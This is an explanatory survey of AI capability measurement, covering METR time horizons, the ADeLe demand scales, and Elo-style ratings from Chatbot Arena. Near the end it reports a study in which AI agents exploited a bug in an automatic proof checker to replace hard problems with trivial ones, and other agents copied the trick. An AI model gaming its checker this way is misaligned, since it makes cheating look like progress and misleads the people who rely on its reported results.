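METR also added tasks that require judgment, and AI systems did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Systems are hard to train for work that a computer can't check, such as choosing a research direction. A horizon of a working week is therefore weak evidence of how AI would do in a week of work where the main difficulty is deciding what to do.

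The growth curve is also poor evidence about the future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves described the past equally well but led to very different predictions. METR had found that exponential growth fitted better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, but that comparison covered only systems released up to March 2025.

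### Equal ratios of time are not equal steps of difficulty

METR plots horizons so that every doubling takes up the same space, and a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The formula makes the same assumption, because it adds the same amount of difficulty for each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible rising curve f, the same for every system:

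log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. A system with a 2-minute horizon that improves by half a unit then has a 30-minute horizon, 15 times as long. If it improves by another half unit, its horizon rises only to 42 minutes. Equal improvements can therefore produce very unequal gains in horizon, as they can in mental age.

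Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flat stretch was just a quirk of the fit by dividing the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their curve did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a straight line, which was a version of METR's formula that gives all systems the same β. That version mostly predicted better than METR's original. Their second statistical model, which also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, beat the straight line on all 12 measures too.

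Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line gave nearly the same answer. The finding therefore changes the history of AI progress more than it changes the latest figures. A jump from 4 to 15 minutes, which looks like almost two doublings, may have been a small advance.

Like the steps on Epoch's index, the units of difficulty depend partly on the logistic curve. But the flat stretch probably doesn't, because systems succeed about equally often on tasks at either end of it, and most smooth curves would give those tasks similar difficulties. The claim that difficulty rises evenly above 30 minutes is less secure, because the rise could look different with another curve.

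Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After they adjusted the zero and unit, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. The straight line was wrong for one stretch of tasks, but METR estimated each system's ability from all of that system's results, so the error had little effect on the estimates. METR's plot is a good record of ability on its tasks, but the labels in minutes are less accurate, at least in the flat stretch.

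An anchor also has to predict difficulty. Human time does this well for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian mention two areas where it does not. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. The straight line also may not continue beyond 30 hours, just as a thermometer may not be accurate outside the range in which someone has checked it. The longest tasks in the November update may be in that unchecked range.

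### How good the human times are

METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used expert estimates instead. These estimates are especially common for the longest tasks, which matter most now. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have times measured from people doing them. METR is open about this, but it means the upper end of the scale relies mainly on estimates of how long people would take.

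ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons, treating the human times as uncertain. The uncertainty from having few attempts per task widened the margins of error by only 14%. But if all the recorded times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. This is a hypothetical scenario, and ErnestScribbler did not find an error of that size.

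The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed was twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Only an error that changes with the length of the task affects the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks. Suppose the recorded times are right for 15-minute tasks, but a typical engineer would need 32 hours for a task recorded as 16. Progress from 15 minutes to 16 hours, which METR would count as six doublings, would then be seven, and the true doubling time would be one-seventh shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

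METR also discarded failed attempts. In the original work, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that, but discarding the attempt loses this information. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

Another critic, Nathan Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. METR answers that it hires skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This answers the worry that they were incompetent, but they could still be unusual. If they were unusually fast, the horizons would be too short, so this bias alone would understate what AI can do.

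A bigger problem is that the contractors had never seen the projects they worked on. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a maintainer 10 minutes can therefore take a contractor 3 hours, and METR would count it as a 3-hour task. METR acknowledges this and suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours.

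### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of the evidence for this comes from METR itself. A program scores every task, so the tasks rarely call for judgment about what counts as a good result. Systems don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, few tasks involve a limited resource, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment. Systems did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, though they had improved at a similar pace on both. METR later found that systems also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

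METR points out that horizons have also grown exponentially in other fields, although their lengths differ widely. In a discussion of the article at Transformer, Witkin answered that this is weak support because the other benchmarks share the same faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times, and AI companies train their systems for all of these tests. Witkin is right that the other benchmarks aren't independent checks. But the faults would have to grow steadily to produce the trend, and it is easier to see how they could distort its speed than create it.

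AI companies can test systems on work that nobody designed as a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimated success rates for AI agents on tasks from the company's own researchers:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Two success rates are just enough to determine the curve, leaving no data to check its shape, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the table. Even so, a 50% horizon of roughly two hours is far shorter than a working week.

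Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds similar horizons for 80% success, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools failed. The Google figure comes from a chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam calculates that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and concludes that the well-known charts badly misrepresent real work.

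The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam's benchmark figures are projections from capability indexes, on which about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is 4 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers used an OpenAI system.

Familiarity with the work could explain much of the difference. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know their projects, an outside contractor might need 5 to 18 times as long. Sixteen minutes would then become 80 minutes to 4.8 hours, and Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about 2 to 7. It isn't clear that OpenAI's times assume this familiarity, since they are estimates, not measurements of its researchers.

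An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes how the company judged success. An AI system classified each task from records of researchers' work, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed a person to intervene at least once. On METR's tasks the system works alone, so OpenAI's agents would probably have done worse on those tasks by METR's standard. Researchers also gave agents more ambitious work over the year. If the newer tasks were harder for their length, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

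The rates also varied a lot with the type of work. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. A company whose researchers mostly asked for monitoring would report a much longer horizon than one whose researchers mostly asked for code, even with the same system.

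METR had already answered Naam's kind of criticism on its website, where it says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's daily work, because METR's tasks need little background knowledge, come mostly from software and related fields, and are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Naam's evidence is therefore a strong objection to forecasts that treat horizons as the length of real jobs, but not to METR's measurements. Someone could measure how much of the gap is due to familiarity by timing both OpenAI's researchers and outside contractors on a sample of OpenAI's tasks.

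METR has also tried measuring AI in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is the better value only below that budget. The measure avoids pass-or-fail scoring and combines the costs of the AI system, the experiments and the human labor.

The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors, and estimates by an AI model, suggested that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI systems, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best made training 1.5% faster. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, partly because most of the contributors' time went into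 ideas that failed. METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, although anyone funding research has to pay for them.

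## Task-demand levels calibrated to the human population

METR can place a task on its scale only after people have attempted it or someone has estimated how long they would take. Another approach is to write down what makes tasks hard and rate any new task by reading it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales, each covering a different demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science.

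### Eighteen rubrics

Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a task harder without requiring more skill. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten simple additions in one question, all of which must be right, have a higher volume than one addition but need no more arithmetic ability. *Atypicality* reflects how unlikely the task is to have already appeared in books or on the internet. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, for instance 75% for a question with four options.

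Each scale has a *rubric*, a written description of the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks per level. In one well-known test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This task may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The team based the spacing of the levels on schooling. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. From statistics on how many people reach each stage, the team inferred that about one person in 10ˡ⁻¹ can answer a question at level l, and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales. Under a stricter definition, at least 95% of random samples of 10ˡ people should contain someone who solves the task. Zhou and colleagues assign the highest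 level that meets this condition, but every higher level would meet it too, so they presumably mean the lowest.

If a share p of people can solve a task, the chance that nobody in a sample of n people solves it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the limits of each level:

| Level | Sample size | Share of people who can solve the task | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% | Everyone |
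| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1 in 10,000 |

The team used these shares as a guide when writing the rubrics but did not check them by giving the tasks to random samples of people.

### From ratings to an ability profile

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, producing about 290,000 ratings. For each rating, it received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The team then had 15 language models answer the questions.

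To measure a model's logical reasoning at each level of that scale, the team uses only questions on which no other demand exceeds that level. They exclude a question at level 3 for logic and level 5 for chemistry, because a model might fail it for lack of chemistry. The team then fits a logistic curve to the success rates across levels and defines the model's ability as the level at which the curve passes 50%. The model's 18 abilities form its *ability profile*.

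Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the questions in that analysis correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Testing another model would not change its ability either. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, considers this a major advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index, where new models and benchmarks can shift existing scores.

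The ability estimates for the strongest models are less certain. Some are above 5, where the rubrics end, so they depend on how the curve continues beyond the hardest questions. To make the curve fall, the team adds an invented data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and gives it half of the total weight in the fit.

Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both test mathematics. The model's abilities are 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logic. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2 and 1 respectively, while OlymMATH Hard demands about 4, and sometimes 5, on both scales. The ratings also suggest that benchmarks often measure something other than what their makers say.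 MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but attention was the only demand that varied enough across its questions, at a high enough level, to meet the team's criteria.

### Predicting success on new tasks

For each language model, the team also trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, using only the 19 numbers for each question. The usual score for such predictions, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The last row comes from the supplement to the *Nature* article, where Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

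| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The 19 numbers still predict better than the single rating on unfamiliar material, where predictions are most useful, but their lead shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. The score for predictions about the reasoning model o1 fell especially far, from 0.85 to 0.71.

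These results support the order of the levels but provide little evidence about their spacing. The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split tasks by conditions such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. If someone renumbered levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the trees could make the same splits and the same predictions. A simple formula that subtracts each demand from the matching ability does use the spacing. It scored 0.76 on familiar tasks, but Zhou and colleagues did not report whether another spacing would have done better.

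### Whether AI raters bring the circle back

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models that answered them. If it gave high ratings to questions it had difficulty answering, the demand levels would partly reflect the performance they were supposed to explain.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five members of the research team rated 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and then settled their larger disagreements through discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth and that human ratings are not a gold standard. Some questions were beyond the raters' expertise, and some disagreements came from differences in language or culture. Because all five raters belonged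 to the team, the check doesn't show that outsiders would interpret the rubrics the same way.

The differences between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings were, on average, almost uncorrelated with GPT-4o's own mistakes (−0.06), although the correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on single scales, with about 50 questions each. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave ratings that agreed with the human ratings nearly as well (0.83) and predicted success about equally well. GPT-4o's overall difficulty rating predicted its own results less well than the 19 numbers did (0.77 against 0.88), but the two should have predicted them about equally well if the ratings mainly reflected what GPT-4o found hard.

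This is fairly good evidence that the circularity is not a serious problem here. Still, language models learn from much the same text, so two models can make the same mistake, just as two thermometers of the same type can share a distortion. Individual ratings can also be far off. For a question about the results of fertilization, the human raters put the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o at 4. Such errors can spread when others reuse the method. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of benchmark questions.

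### Two ways to give a level meaning

A driving test is *criterion-referenced*, because a candidate passes by doing certain things, regardless of how many other people can do them. An IQ score is *norm-referenced*, because it measures how someone compares with other people. The rubrics' wording is criterion-referenced, since it describes what a task requires. But the rule that one person in ten can solve a level 2 task is norm-referenced, and the rubrics don't guarantee that it holds.

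Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to connect the two. Several of them had also worked on the rubrics. They define the level of a task as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed under exam conditions, and the base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, a task that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, and one that 1% can solve is at level 2. The population includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI system can match the average of this population more easily than that of healthy, educated adults.

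No test has been given to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used an AI model to estimate the world's success rate on questions from five tests. The test takers included 15-year-olds in PISA, the international school survey; younger pupils in TIMSS, a similar survey; British adults aged 40 to 69; and volunteers, many of them American students, who took the online reasoning test ICAR. The researchers gave the model each question, the test takers' success rate on it and a description of the test takers. The model's estimate took account of age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

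One PISA question gives the formula n/P = 140, which relates a man's steps per minute, n, to the length of his pace in metres, P. It asks how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 112 steps a minute and so covers 89.6 metres, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the PISA sample, 19% got this right. The AI model gives its estimate for the world as a single percentage, but a demographer could make the same adjustment openly by weighting each group by its size. The figures here are invented:

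| Group | Share of the world | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under 15 | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Others who finished secondary school | 35% | 15% | 5.25% |
| Others who did not | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Whole world | 100% | | About 7% |

With a base of 10, the level is −log₁₀(0.07), or 1.15. The unadjusted PISA rate would have given 0.72. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the estimate, since an estimated success rate twice the true rate lowers the level by only 0.3.

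### How well the extrapolation works

Nobody knows the world's true success rates, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five AI models the success rate of one group within a test, such as the men or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took it. On ICAR the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the group's own rate left unadjusted.

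On TIMSS, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, while the unadjusted rate of a single country was off by 13. The models also ordered the questions less accurately, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 against 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The correlation was highest, at 0.59, in a group of mostly Western countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and only 0.02 in a second group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues read this as evidence that the method fails predictably with cultural distance. Most of the world's people live outside the countries where it worked best.

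The models also disagreed when they estimated rates for the whole world. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the reference values by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates therefore differed from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average.

### Comparing levels on different scales

If the original rule were right, the world population's success rate would fall tenfold with each level on every scale. Romero and colleagues estimated the actual factor, or base, for each scale or group of scales, using the questions on which the relevant demand was highest. The last column shows how many times rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 5.

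| Demand | Base B | Fall in success from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 10,000 times |
| Volume | 32 | 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times |

These differences are very large, so level 4 in attention is not comparable to level 4 in spatial reasoning on the current rubrics. On the adjusted scales, Romero and colleagues find that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

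The bases are doubtful. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages, and for understanding other minds the line slopes the wrong way, because people did better on questions rated higher. The low bases may also reflect the choice of tests. Examiners seldom include a question that only one pupil in 10,000 can answer, because it would not distinguish among the rest. The level 5 questions in these tests are therefore probably among the easiest that deserve that rating. Volume has a different problem, because its rubric describes how long a competent person needs, and many people may be able to do a long task.

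The choice of base can matter more than the extrapolation. Changing the base from 10 to 1.74, the more precise figure for quantitative reasoning, raises the level of Bernard's walk from 1.15 to 4.8. Overestimating the success rate by a factor of two then lowers the level by 1.25 instead of 0.3.

Both papers call their scales ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. This depends on where zero is, and the papers put it in different places. A task that 1% of people can solve is at level 2 by Romero and colleagues' formula, at 2.5 by another version they use for calibration, and at 3 by the original rule of thumb. A task that one person in 10,000 can solve is at 4, 4.5 or 5. Only the first of these scales puts the second task at twice the level of the first. Zhou and colleagues say that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, but this can't be true in general.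 If a system's log-odds on a task are −2, a 12% chance of success, halving them gives −1, a 27% chance, so the task with twice the demand would be easier.

### Levels above the best human

Romero and colleagues answer the objection that it is circular to set a scale by people and then compare people with AI on it. They say one could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure both feet and other objects. This is a good defence of the unit, but a foot puts objects in the same order as any other unit of length would, whereas the share of people who succeed orders tasks by how hard they are for people. For example, few people can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but any computer can multiply them. The predictions of AI success show that the rubrics' order of tasks carries over to language models to a fair extent, but they don't show that the order given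 by the share of people who succeed does.

The formula also has an upper limit. With a population of about 8 billion and a base of 10, a task that only one person can do is at level 9.9. A problem that nobody can solve has p = 0 and therefore no level. The limit depends on the base, so it would be about 6.6 for volume and 41 for quantitative reasoning.

Direct testing becomes impractical well below that limit. At level 5, where one person in 100,000 succeeds, researchers would have to test about a million people to find ten who could do the task. Zhou and colleagues plan to rate the tasks now at 5+ with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. They have few good questions at that level, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger AI systems have appeared since it developed the scales. A rubric could still describe what makes one superhuman task harder than another, but researchers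 could no longer use the share of people who succeed to determine how far apart the levels are.

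## Ratings from head-to-head contests

Two systems can compete at a task too hard for any human to mark. In chess, for example, the rules determine which program won, and the referee doesn't need to know which moves were good. Ratings based on such results need neither an answer key nor a sample of human test takers, so they can still rank systems that no person can match.

### From wins to strengths

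The usual model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every player a strength, which is a positive number. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A wins 75% of their games, which is odds of 3 to 1. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the test item.

The strengths are calculated from the results. Suppose A beats B in 75 games out of 100, and B beats C in two games out of three. If B's strength is 1, A's is 3 and C's is 0.5. The model then predicts that A will beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, which games between A and C can test. If C won most of those games, no set of strengths would fit all the results, as with rock, paper and scissors.

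Chess players use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

Strengths of 3 and 1 are therefore 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points, apart.

| Elo gap | Odds for the stronger player | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 191 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
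| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale. A player with strength 0 would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Elo ratings form only an interval scale, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. Ratios of strengths are meaningful because people can count wins and losses, much as ratios on Thomson's 1854 scale are meaningful because of quantities of heat. The spacing is still partly conventional, as it is in the Rasch model.

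### Winning is not the same as ability

The odds depend on the contest as well as the players. If the odds that A beats B in a single game are 3 to 1, A wins 84% of best-of-three matches. The odds rise to 5.4 to 1 and the rating gap grows from 191 to 293 points, though neither player has improved. Adding luck to a game, for example with dice, narrows the gap because weaker players win more often.

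Any test can be made into a contest by letting the higher score win. Suppose one system always solves 91 problems out of 100 and another always solves 90. The better system wins every time, so its odds of winning are infinite, but it solves only about 1% more problems. A ratio of winning odds is therefore not a ratio of mathematical ability.

Strength in one game also does not imply strength at anything else. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that people easily assume that it does, because a person who played like the chess computer Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo would have to be very clever.

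Even the rating of a single game can depend on a technical choice. Many Elo systems update ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

A player who wins a game they had a 75% chance of winning gains 5 points if K is 20 and 10 points if K is 40, so a larger K gives recent luck more influence. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games of an online strategy game. The estimated chance that at least one of the 571 regular players deserved a rating as high as the agent's was 0.2% with K at 10, 3% with K at 20, and 11% with K at 40, all based on the same games.

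### Chess engines and the draw

The best chess engines no longer lose to people. When these engines play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, because they lose only by making a clear mistake and they almost never make one.

When two chess engines draw most of their games, the rating gap between them can depend largely on how draws are counted. Suppose engine A plays 100 games against engine B, winning 3, losing 1 and drawing 96. If a draw counts as half a win, A scores 51% and is 7 Elo points ahead. If draws are left out, A scores 75% in the remaining games and is 191 points ahead.

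To get more decisive games, testers start from positions where one side already has an advantage. Better engines more often win with the advantage and draw against it. But two top engines would hardly ever reach such positions on their own, so this rating measures skill at a somewhat different game. Ordinary play could not rank two engines that never made a mistake, even if one of them set its opponents much harder problems.

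### Letting people vote

Ordinary conversation has no rules that decide a winner, so Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called LMArena, relies on its visitors' votes. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site turns these votes into ratings. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, counts a tie as half a win for each side, and sets the scale's zero point by giving one older model a fixed 1,114 points.

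People's choices between two answers are steadier over time than their judgments of whether the answers are good enough. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, which fits the idea that better models had raised people's expectations.

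Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, a gap of about 220 Elo points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The unchanged models can serve as fixed points. When the team used verdicts on other unchanged models to correct for each month's standards, the average drift fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

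Voters can be consistent and still reward the wrong qualities. *RSI Arena* (2026), which reports 795 votes on ten models, finds a correlation of 0.78 between a model's rating and the typical length of its answers. A statistical correction for length and formatting lowers this only to 0.72. Answers with lists and bold text also tended to win. Some of the correlation with length may exist because better models write longer answers, since the ratings also correlated with benchmark results, at 0.73. Ten models are too few to separate this effect from a preference for length itself.

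Voters don't always favour length. In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared short role-play replies using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer reply won only 51% of the time.

### Small leads and the choice of opponents

Huang and colleagues found that removing just 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models on Chatbot Arena, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The team searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would hardly matter. This suggests that the two models were practically tied, which a list of ranks doesn't show. Basketball ratings have the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 games swaps the top two teams. The ranking on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was more robust, since changing the leader required removing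 92 of 3,355 votes.

A model's rating also depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose A and B beat each other equally often, and so do B and C, but A beats C 75% of the time. No set of ratings fits all three results. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best fit puts A about 60 Elo points above B, although without C they would be level. This can happen with chatbots because they have different strengths and weaknesses. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that, in about 100,000 real votes, including or excluding one family of models could move another model by up to 1 to 4 places. Random variation in the votes explained only some of this movement.

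The website chooses which models compete in each contest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A model that no longer competes keeps a rating based on old opponents and prompts, which may not reflect how it would perform now.

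### Publishing only the best score

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The version with the highest score is probably lucky as well as good. To show the effect of luck, the team entered two identical copies of a model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

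Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage, but not the advantage of choosing a version that suits the site's voters. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them, though chance could explain part of that gap too.

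Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of the problems is disputed. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because its result doesn't depend on assumptions about what any company intended.

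Despite these distortions, the ratings reflect more than voters' tastes. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used them to predict the scores of 38 models on six benchmarks. The typical error was 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for predictions from training computation and 15 for predictions from release dates. Pimpale and colleagues point out that Elo ratings never saturate but are meaningful only within the pool of models that produced them. A rating of 1,300 from one year can't be compared with 1,300 from another unless enough models appear in both pools.

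### Contests beyond human level

Votes become less useful when people can't tell which answer is better. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect comparisons with human performance to stop distinguishing between superhuman systems, and they list several possible replacements.

Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, can show which of two systems wins at any level of play, as long as the games are not all draws. They can't reveal a weakness that no opponent exploits. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) mentions that Go programs that play far above human level can lose to simple strategies designed to beat them. A program's rating would not reflect this weakness until such an opponent joined the pool.

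Another proposal is for one AI system to set problems that separate the others as sharply as possible. This can reveal differences that no human examiner would think of testing, but a person or a program still has to check the solutions. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If the agents had been scored with that checker, their cheating would have looked like progress in mathematics.

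A system might also win many such contests without being good at much else. Genewein and colleagues consider choosing a practical set of tests to measure general ability above the human level an open problem.

### Catching contradictions

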